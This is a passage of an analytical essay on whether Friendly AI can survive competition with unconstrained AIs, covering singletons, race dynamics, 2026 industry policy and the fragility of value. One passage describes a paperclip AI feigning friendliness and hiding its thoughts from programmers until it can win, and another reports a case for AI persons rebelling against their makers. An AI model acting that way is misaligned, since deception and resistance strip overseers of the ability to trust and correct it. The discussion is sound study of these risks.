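A little kindness therefore solves the mild cases, where the filter costs $50, but not the severe ones. It might also make owners more willing to accept a law requiring filters, though even selfish owners should vote for that law, since it leaves each of them with $700 a month instead of nothing. But kindness can't withstand selection against it. If owners who buy filters go bankrupt and their competitors take over the farms, the average owner becomes less kind over time, which is what Bostrom and Alexander feared.

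Alexander had also defended monarchy up to a point, arguing that a king has already won every competition and so has no incentive to sacrifice anything. Several readers objected that no king has ever been in that position, because kings depend on generals and officials and have to keep competing with anyone who might replace them. The objection is a good one against human rulers, but a superintelligence might need no generals. That would make Alexander's gardener much more secure than a king, but nobody could remove it if it turned out to be a bad one.

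### Races that everyone would rather leave

Some races might end without a single power controlling the competitors. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith complained that writers on this subject, including Alexander, often conflate two problems that have different solutions.

In one kind of race, every competitor would be better off if all of them slowed down. Two countries that fear each other both build large arsenals, though both would prefer small ones and more money for other things. Similarly, two AIs that race to settle space burn resources that both wanted to use. Suppose racing destroys half of the resources, and the AIs expect to split whatever remains equally. Each expects 25% if they race and 50% if they agree not to, even if one wants paperclips and the other wants human flourishing. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may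 make it easier to make credible promises.

In the other kind of conflict, one agent wants to race for its own sake, as Carlsmith's locusts do. A Friendly AI that held back, hoping the other agent would do the same, would lose ground. Since no bargain is possible, the only remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or from becoming strong enough to matter.

Even where a bargain exists, the parties have to be able to trust it. Suppose that a party which secretly keeps racing gains $g$ if nobody notices, and loses $L$ if the others catch it. If it cares only about results, it will keep the agreement when the chance $q$ of being caught satisfies

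$$qL > (1-q)g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

When cheating would gain nine times what getting caught would lose, inspectors have to catch more than 90% of cheats to deter it. If the race is for a single decisive prize, they also have to catch cheats before one of them wins, because nobody can punish the winner afterwards.

A party's temptation to cheat on an agreement depends on what it wants. Carlsmith points out, in an essay on Alexander and Yudkowsky, that agents vary widely in how much they would gain from ruling the universe. An agent that benefits less and less from each extra resource has little reason to fight for all of them, and an agent whose goals end next year has no use for power after that. If an AI could get 90% of what it wants from a small, secure share, it should start a war for everything only if it is more than 90% sure of winning. Land's intelligence optimiser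 is harder to satisfy, because there is always more intelligence to gain. But it might still agree to limit the competition if racing would use up resources it needs for thinking.

### What it would take to prevent a rival

Carlsmith's remedies for the locust problem are to forbid the creation of agents with locust-like values, or to limit space settlement, reproduction, technical progress or the build-up of weapons. Someone would have to enforce these rules everywhere. He compared this approach to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

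A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed a milder rule that would ban only the locusts' values. Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban would be easier to live with, but said one would first have to consider the other ways good values might lose, such as by refusing to lie or having fragile people to protect. A ban on locusts would not prevent competition from an AI that is merely willing to lie. Enforcement would also have to cover half-locusts before competition turned them into full ones.

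He doubts that anyone can be sure such control is possible. Those in charge would need great foresight and would have to deal with both internal conflicts and outside threats. Selection happens at many levels at once, among firms, ideas and parts of a single organisation, and it isn't clear what it would mean to stop all of it. Another questioner suggested that a civilisation that had limited its growth to preserve goodness might one day meet an alien civilisation that had not. Carlsmith accepted that the civilisation that had limited its growth would probably lose, but he guesses that life is too rare for any such alien civilisation to be within reach.

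He also worries about what would happen if central control succeeded. Its supporters tend to picture the version they like, and may get a tyranny or a stagnant monopoly that prevents anyone from learning anything new. Alexander recognized this danger. He wrote that with everything under one coordinator "you risk Stalin", and that with no central authority you are stuck in every trap that competition creates. Carlsmith thinks that Alexander, and often Yudkowsky too, chose the first risk. Yudkowsky has argued that humanity survives only if someone uses AI to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, which he offers as a rough measure of the power required and not as a plan. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

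Carlsmith finds the gardener awkwardly similar to the paperclip AI, since both take control of everything and differ only in what they want. To Yudkowsky, that is the difference that matters. But people have learned from history to distrust anyone who seeks unlimited power for a good cause, and they developed checks and balances because they often couldn't tell in advance whose cause was good. An AI's makers would be in the same position if they weren't sure they had given it the right values.

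A simple calculation shows what the choice turns on. Let a good singleton be worth 1, and uncontrolled competition $k$. Let a bad singleton be worth $-b$, and let $c$ be the chance that the singleton is good. Installing it is better than letting the race continue when

$$c - (1-c)b > k$$

If $k$ is 0.2 and a bad singleton would be worthless ($b = 0$), a 20% chance of a good one is enough to break even. If a bad singleton would be as bad as a good one is good, the break-even chance rises to 60%. People who agree about competition can therefore disagree about whether a singleton is worth the risk, because some expect a failed one to fill the universe with paperclips and others expect it to run prison camps forever.

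The value of $k$ is just as uncertain. Carlsmith thinks a world of unrestrained competition might be terrible, but in his talk he also gave reasons it might not be. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be intelligent. If any mind that models itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might form something like an ecosystem, with many changing ways of life, instead of one pattern repeated everywhere. He was less hopeful about kindness, since powerful agents can cooperate with one another and still have no use for the weak. He still thinks the best futures require limits on competition, at least on the locusts, despite the dangers of imposing them.

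### Whether development would escape

Accelerationists, who want technological competition to go faster, doubt that limits on it would work in practice. Land argued that capital can evade any government that tries to control it. Jessica Taylor applied this to AI in her review of his book. She expects that if Land's followers were opposed only by people who want an ordinary life and a ban on dangerous AI, the ban would slow development for a while, then fail as the work moved to encrypted networks and less regulated countries. She thinks a permanent ban on thinking machines is probably infeasible.

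However, AI developers can escape restrictions only if they have somewhere else to go. Encrypted money can cross a border in seconds, but developers train the most capable AI systems in very large data centres, on specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A government can detect a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, and a country that refuses to restrict AI still depends on others for the chips. Land himself conceded that China had prevented capitalism extremely well, and China did so without controlling the rest of the world's supplies.

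The objection becomes stronger over time, because better methods let developers do the same work with less hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips needed to train a dangerous system halves every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years, and inspectors who now have to watch a few dozen sites would then have to watch every office building. A restriction that works at first would have to become steadily more intrusive, until it was much closer to Alexander's gardener than to an arms control treaty.

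But a defender of Friendly AI needs the restriction to last only until Friendly AI is built. Taylor distinguishes people who want to stop AI from people who want time to build Friendly AI, and she expects the second group to ally with the first to slow everyone else down. She thinks their task is harder than that of Land's followers, but that their winning "doesn't seem totally impossible". If the restriction lasts ten years and building Friendly AI takes eight, an unconstrained AI that escapes the restriction in the eleventh year comes too late. If building Friendly AI takes thirty years, the restriction only changes who builds the unconstrained AI and where.

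Taylor also used one of Land's own ideas against him. Land thinks that governments should compete like businesses and learn by experiment, with people free to leave the ones that fail. Taylor asked why a government that was good enough at learning couldn't learn by itself what it would otherwise learn from outside competition. People would then gain nothing by leaving, and the government could become a singleton. This is a good objection to the claim that competition can never end. It helps the case for Friendly AI less, because such a government would keep up by adopting whatever competition rewards, perhaps including a lack of concern for people.

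Some accelerationists would say that nobody should want to stop the race, even if it were possible. Carlsmith thinks few of them go that far, but he answers the "might makes right" view because he sees some of it in Land. He argues that someone who sides with whatever wins must do so regardless of whom it puts in prison camps, and even if it is a mindless grey goo. He adds that physics suggests the eventual winner will be empty space, which will win without anyone's help.

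### Whether a singleton's goals would have to change

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the 2026 essay in Land's defence, describes a singleton's lasting control as the crux of the dispute. It grants that an AI with a foolish goal might need to win only once and could then halt the competition. But it denies that victory would let the AI stop thinking. To keep control, a singleton would have to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system, police its own descendants and prepare for dangers it can't fully model. The author infers that a singleton never escapes the pressure to become more intelligent.

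All of that may be true without the singleton's final goal changing. If a paperclip AI needs more intelligence to protect its paperclips, it has an instrumental reason to acquire it, just as it did before it won. At that stage, a rival whose only goal was intelligence could have displaced it. A singleton that thinks too little may still suffer an accident, but there is no longer an intelligence optimiser to replace it.

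Competition could still arise inside a singleton. Alexander gives cancer as an example of competition, since a cell that stops cooperating and copies itself can outgrow its neighbours, and only the immune system keeps this in check. A singleton that spread over a solar system would have many parts that must act on their own, because light takes hours to cross it. If some parts began to value their own growth and spread faster than the rest could correct them, the singleton's goals would in effect change, even if its original goal was still written down. The essay's case therefore depends on the singleton having descendants to police, not on how much thinking the policing requires. Greater intelligence might give the parts new ways to rebel, but it would also help the singleton check them.

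Another argument is that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires an AI reflective enough to conquer everything yet unable to notice that its goal is an accident of training. But the AI could notice this and still pursue the goal, just as a chess player can know they took up the game to impress people and still want to play.

A singleton could keep its goal and still have little left for paperclips or people if it had to use nearly everything it owned to guard against unknown threats. How much it would need depends on what could threaten it. A singleton that allowed no one else to build powerful AIs would face fewer threats than one that allowed many, so it could protect itself by limiting others instead of by improving itself. That weakens the competitive pressure the essay describes, but it makes Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power more serious.

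### What developers and governments did in 2026

The companies that build advanced AI want to use what they would win, so an agreement could end their race. Their conduct in 2026 shows how hard that is, even when several of them say they would like to slow down.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more dangerous, once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A developer known for caution had thus adopted as policy the reasoning of the first horn, that a pause by one company helps little if an equally capable rival continues. But when two companies are level and both follow such a rule, neither pauses,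 even if each would gladly do so along with the other.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to limit the competition. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

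The evaluators are the only measure a company can adopt alone without falling far behind. They don't slow anyone down by themselves, but they could make it more likely that a company breaking a later agreement on pace would be detected. Without that chance of detection, the agreement would achieve little. It would also have to include the companies that see no need for it, because any company that stayed outside would gain from the others' restraint, just as a fish farmer without a filter gains from the other farmers' filters.

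Governments could compel the holdouts, but so far the American government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an accord to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. Although auditors might expose a careless developer, they have no power to make companies wait for a more careful competitor.

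Any national limit is also open to the escape argument, because it does not bind developers in other countries. This is why Amodei's proposal ended with global cooperation. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The channel may keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and a treaty would have to begin with regular talks. Neither the channel nor the dialogue commits either country to a slower pace, and the day after the American announcement Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

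## Whether alignment that costs nothing changes anything

If human desires don't slow an AI's self-improvement at all, no rival can overtake it by improving itself faster, and the first horn of the dilemma fails. According to the second horn, such an AI will act just as an unconstrained AI would (step 6), so its makers gained nothing by making it Friendly. Step 6 doesn't follow from the rest of the argument, but it could still be nearly true in practice. Jessica Taylor gives the best reason to think so.

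### A million years of agreement

In her review of Land's book, Taylor argues that a Friendly AI and the paperclip AI would both want to turn most of the Earth into computing hardware, convert living things into simulations or tiny machines, harvest the Sun's energy faster, and send self-replicating probes across the galaxy. They would disagree only about whether the probes should eventually build some kind of human utopia or vast structures of paperclips. Taylor calls this a disagreement over "luxury consumerism" and expects it to matter only after millions of years. A patient AI gathers resources first whatever its goal, which is also why some goals are capability-neutral.

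Even if Taylor is right about the timing, Friendliness would eventually make an enormous difference. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so two AIs that began to act differently after a million years would have acted alike for only about 0.02% of that time.

People alive today have more reason to worry about the first million years, because they live on the planet that both AIs would dismantle. In the comments on her review, Taylor wrote that a Friendly AI might still take humans apart, but scan them into a simulation and augment them, as an example of the luxuries she had in mind for the far future. But the AI would have to scan people before it dismantled the planet, because it can't scan a brain that no longer exists. The two AIs would therefore differ at the start on whether anything of the people on Earth survives.

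Storing the scans would take very little matter. Suppose, as a rough guess, that a record of one brain takes $10^{17}$ bits and the AI needs a million atoms to store each bit. Records of eight billion people would use about $8 \times 10^{32}$ atoms. The Earth contains about $10^{50}$, so the AI would use less than one part in $10^{17}$ of the planet. The time and equipment needed for scanning would probably be a greater loss to the AI.

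Many people believe that a copy of them would be someone else, and they would regard this treatment as murder. An AI that worked out what people would want if they knew more might find that they would consent, or that they wouldn't. If they wouldn't, a Friendly AI would have to leave them alive on a habitable planet, and the first two items on Taylor's list of shared priorities would no longer be shared. The AI could still harvest sunlight that misses the Earth and build its probes from other planets, since the Earth has only about 1/450 of the total mass of the Sun's planets.

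The two AIs might also look the same in an earlier period, for a different reason. In an exchange that Econlib (2016) published, Yudkowsky said that a paperclip AI, to reach its goal, would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, hide its real thoughts from them, and give no sign of its true values until it was almost certain of winning. So both AIs would treat people well while people still controlled the hardware, but the paperclip AI would only be imitating the Friendly one and would stop when it no longer needed people's cooperation.

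### Equal capability and unequal results

Two AIs can also stay equally capable while people fare very differently under them. Imagine that both study proteins to build computers out of molecules, and on the same day learn how to stop the malaria parasite. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. The Friendly AI takes a second to send the method to every health ministry, while the unconstrained AI has no reason to send it. Ten years later, their computers are equally powerful, but about six million more people could be alive under the Friendly AI.

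A defender of step 6 can object that even a one-second message uses a little energy. To see how much this matters, let $G(p)$ be the capability that an AI gains from a plan $p$, let $G^*$ be the most it could gain from any plan, and let $W(p)$ be how well people fare. A Friendly AI that refuses to give up any capability at all chooses

$$\max W(p) \quad \text{such that} \quad G(p) = G^*$$

Human desires only break ties here, between plans that achieve $G^*$. If only one plan does, the Friendly AI has to follow it whatever the plan does to people, and step 6 is true. Exact ties may be rare for a mind that can measure tiny differences, so an AI that gave up nothing might do very little for anyone.

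Now let the AI give up a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its capability, so that it can choose any plan with

$$G(p) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,G^*$$

Even if $\varepsilon$ is a millionth, the AI can send the message about malaria, spare a town when an empty site is nearly as good, and keep records of everyone. No real AI could predict the results of its plans that precisely, so it would rate many plans as equally good. The second horn is therefore most convincing when applied to an AI that has perfect foresight and tolerates no loss, and such an AI may be impossible.

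### What it takes to protect people early

Some kinds of protection require more than a millionth. People need a tolerable climate, and an AI that grows as fast as it can on one planet will eventually overheat it. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. If an AI doubled that ten times with nuclear power, nearly all of the energy would end up as heat, equal to about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. A simple estimate of the warming, which leaves out melting ice and extra water vapour, is about 10°C.

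A Friendly AI might stop after six doublings, when warming was still under one degree, and wait until it could build in space. A rival that went on to ten doublings would be 16 times as large, and the Friendly AI would make up about 6% of their combined size. Its restraint wouldn't protect anyone, because the rival would be heating the same planet. The Friendly AI would have to stop the rival, or keep pace and try to shelter people from the heat.

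The more an AI does for people at the beginning, the harder it is to believe that its goals don't affect its capabilities. A goal that the AI postpones does nothing for people alive now, and keeping the Earth habitable for them during a race may be a serious handicap.

If a loss is small or happens only once, the AI can protect people and still compete. Pausing for a few weeks to scan people or move them out of danger would reduce its share of resources only once. By the earlier arithmetic, even a fixed upkeep of a tenth of its starting resources would leave it with nearly half of the total. Either measure would reduce the AI's share somewhat, but could decide whether anyone survives. The dilemma leaves out this case because it assumes that an AI either gives up nothing or loses. The heat example is harder to answer because it involves a loss of several doublings. That loss would matter much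 less if the AI had no close rival, or if it improved mainly through better software instead of more power.

### Intelligence as the only guide

A critic could accept that Friendliness would make a difference but think it would be the wrong one. Land trusted nothing above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, which is the point of his will-to-think. In "Intelligence and the Good" he wrote that even a dim and confused struggle towards greater intelligence is good, because it improves the one who struggles. In "Hell-Baked" he argued from history that natural selection produced everything anyone values by killing most of what arose, and that whatever escapes selection degenerates. If so, a Friendly AI that sheltered people from competition would slowly ruin what it was meant to protect.

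The historical argument doesn't show that only selection can preserve the abilities it produced. An engineer can maintain a bridge without repeating the failures that taught people how to build one, and an AI that understood human abilities could maintain those too. Land is right that nobody has yet maintained a whole species' abilities without selection.

Trust in intelligence also depends on what the agent wants. A patient relies on a surgeon's judgement because the surgeon is skilled and wants the patient to live. If the surgeon wanted to sell the patient's kidneys, greater skill would make the operation more dangerous. Intelligence is a good guide for people whose ends it serves, so they can't work out from intelligence alone whose ends it ought to serve.

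The 2026 essay in Land's defence gave a more appealing version. It argued that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are "dead residue", but that a universe organised around growing intelligence, complexity and agency would be valuable even without humans, since no other process we know of can generate new value. When a reader asked what "value" meant, the author answered that it meant the presence of interesting things, as judged by the most intelligent agent available.

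That definition undermines the example. If the paperclip AI were the most intelligent agent available and found paperclips more interesting than anything else, a universe full of them would be extremely valuable by that definition. One reply is that no highly intelligent agent would judge so badly, but this assumes that intelligence leads minds to similar values, and the evidence for that is weak. Another is to drop the definition and appeal to things that most readers already admire, such as understanding and beauty. Many readers would find that persuasive, but they would be judging the future by standards they have because they are human.

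### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

Yudkowsky had made this last point earlier, in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it inherits human morals in detail. It must also inherit what he called metamorals, the standards by which people revise their morals.

He supported the claim by imagining minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part. One mind lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another has the feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether the third mind was possible, because consciousness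 still confused him.

Yudkowsky argued that a successful mind need not dislike repetition, because exploring is useful only up to a point. An AI that wants the best possible paperclip factory might test a thousand designs, but once further tests are unlikely to find a better one, it should build the best design over and over. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which he regarded as an accident of how evolution solved the problem of how much to explore.

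How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. Give each of $n$ parts a score $v_i$ between 0 and 1. The value of a future might be their product or their average:

$$V = v_1 v_2 \cdots v_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad V = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_n}{n}$$

If value has ten parts and an AI gets nine right but omits the tenth, the product of its scores is zero and the average is 0.9. Yudkowsky thought that losing some parts would destroy all the value, as in the product, but he conceded that not every loss would. Consciousness is his most convincing case, because it is hard to see what could make up for its absence. Boredom is less convincing, because most people would still prefer a universe that repeats one wonderful experience forever to one full of paperclips, though the repetition may be a sad waste.

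Yudkowsky also answered people who call it bigoted to bind the future to human prejudices. He said he would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and that this is what the future looks like "if things go right". Anyone who would welcome those beings but not the paperclips is using a standard that exists in human brains. Unless something with that standard influences the future, nothing will be working to bring such a galaxy about.

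If he is right, the second horn is badly wrong, since even alignment that put an AI at no competitive disadvantage would decide whether the future was worth anything. The best counterexample to his view is other animals. Most people think an octopus's life is worth more than a paperclip, even though the octopus has not inherited human morals. The ability to feel pleasure and pain seems to have evolved more than once, so a future shaped by different evolved beings might be worse than ours without being worthless. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI need not have evolved anything like an octopus did. Much depends on whether competition among AIs would produce minds like ours again.

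### Could competition produce values we would recognise?

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) agrees that if one AI takes over everything, its alignment matters more than almost anything else. He considers the case where perhaps trillions of AIs compete and none wins. He points out that plankton have lived under severe competition for a very long time without one super-plankton replacing all the others, whereas many people expect competition among AIs to destroy every value except the pursuit of power.

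Part of the reason is that an organism has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything. A species that becomes very common also gives others a reason to specialise in fighting or exploiting it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Beren compares it to politics, where weaker parties band together against someone who is taking over. This counts against Land's claim that one kind of mind will beat all others, though variety alone doesn't make an outcome valuable.

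On value, he looks at how selection shaped humans and other social animals. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone, but they have to keep their members from cheating. Affection keeps allies together, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Curiosity makes a learner try new things, though Yudkowsky thought a mind would do so only until it found a good enough option. Moral ideas such as honour and duty came later, as people put what had worked into words and taught it to their children. AIs that faced similar problems might invent similar solutions.

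AIs might also cooperate in very different ways from humans. One reader of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a copy of the talk posted on LessWrong, argued that evolution could have made tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs are for walking, and cooperation among AIs might likewise share only a general purpose with human friendship.

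Beren gives several conditions for such values to arise. The agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and ways to communicate and to remember who cheated. The reason for memory comes from game theory. Suppose an agent gets $R$ each time it cooperates with a partner, $T$ if it cheats, and $P$ each time after that, because the partner will no longer cooperate. If $w$ is the chance that they meet again after each encounter, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

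$$\frac{R}{1-w} \ge T + \frac{wP}{1-w}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, honesty pays if the chance of meeting again is at least 50%.

The formula also shows why equal power matters. Suppose an AI can take what people have and then do just as well without their cooperation, so that $P$ is 3 instead of 1. Cooperating would then be worthwhile only if $w$ were 1, so any chance that the relationship will end makes cheating better. AIs could therefore become loyal and honest with one another while treating people the way people treat chickens, which can neither trade nor retaliate. In such a world, people would depend completely on Friendliness, which would add a concern for those who have nothing to offer.

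Greater intelligence could also make AIs less like us. Beren regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for agents that can't work out the consequences of each theft. An AI with enough computing power might calculate every time whether stealing would benefit it. It might nearly always decide not to steal, and its society might look civilised, but he doubts the AI would have values in the sense moral philosophers mean. This counts against the view that value grows along with intelligence.

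### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to Friendly AI for a different reason, which is the power it would have. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that people should refuse to become pets even if their owner is kind.

He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can ignore what those it affects see as their interests. A dog with a gentle owner is dominated in this sense, because it runs about the house only as long as the owner allows it.

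Sparrow argues that we would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it interfered only for our good, or only after asking us what we want. On his account, people are free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so only its own wishes would restrain it. He thinks we would be unfree even if its makers could guarantee that it would never wish us harm, because it could still harm us if it wanted to. He admits that this case stretches ordinary ideas of freedom to their limits. We would be safe from domination only if it were unable to want to harm us, and he doubts that anyone could build that into a superintelligence. Fixing its wishes permanently would also preserve any mistake its makers had made about our interests.

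If Sparrow is right, part of the second horn still holds. A Friendly AI as capable as an unconstrained one has the same capacity to interfere with people, so by Pettit's measure, alignment that doesn't reduce capability does nothing for their freedom. To be free, people would need a reliable way to stop the AI, and a human veto is the constraint that slows an AI most as it gets faster. On this view, a Friendly AI can give people long and pleasant lives without losing capability, but it must give up some capability for them to be free.

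The best reply is that freedom isn't all that matters. A pet is much better off with a kind owner than a cruel one, and people would have good reason to care which kind they got. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. He advises reconsidering whether anyone should be researching AI at all, which would avoid the problem if everyone took the advice. But if only careful developers took it, a careless one could still build a superintelligence, and people would have a master anyway.

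The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel worries instead about the AI's freedom. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025), he argues that if AIs are persons, it is wrong to design them to want nothing more than to serve us, however much they enjoy it. He thinks a person with self-respect should be ready to reject other people's values, and even to rebel if the oppression is bad enough. Sparrow fears a superintelligence with that kind of independence. Developers could satisfy both philosophers by building a superintelligence that isn't a person, if they knew how and could keep the power to stop it.

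### Why only humans?

Some philosophers think that harm to humans isn't enough reason to build an AI that puts humans first. They would prefer an impartial AI that considers the interests of every being that can be harmed or helped. A human-friendly AI might treat animals well when that suited people, but it would ignore animals' interests whenever they conflicted with ours. Such conflicts are common, since people kill tens of billions of farm animals a year.

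The argument also covers animals that don't exist yet. Species alive today could have descendants with minds equal or superior to ours, and an AI that served only humans might prevent those descendants from evolving. The most extreme version is that if the best possible world were populated by morally better creatures than us, an impartial AI ought to create that world even if it didn't include us.

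If this argument is sound, Friendly AI is aimed at the wrong beneficiaries. Like other complaints that Friendly AI serves the wrong values, the argument doesn't support the second horn. A defender of Friendly AI can also reply that people don't value only humans. Many already care about animals, and an AI that worked out what people would want if they knew more might care about animals far more than we do now. This reply is weaker if well-informed people would still prefer their own species, and nobody knows whether they would.

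An impartial AI would face the same competition as a human-friendly one, because its values would also direct its actions. It might be at a greater disadvantage, since it would have to preserve forests and reefs as well as cities, leaving it even less of the Earth to use during an early race.
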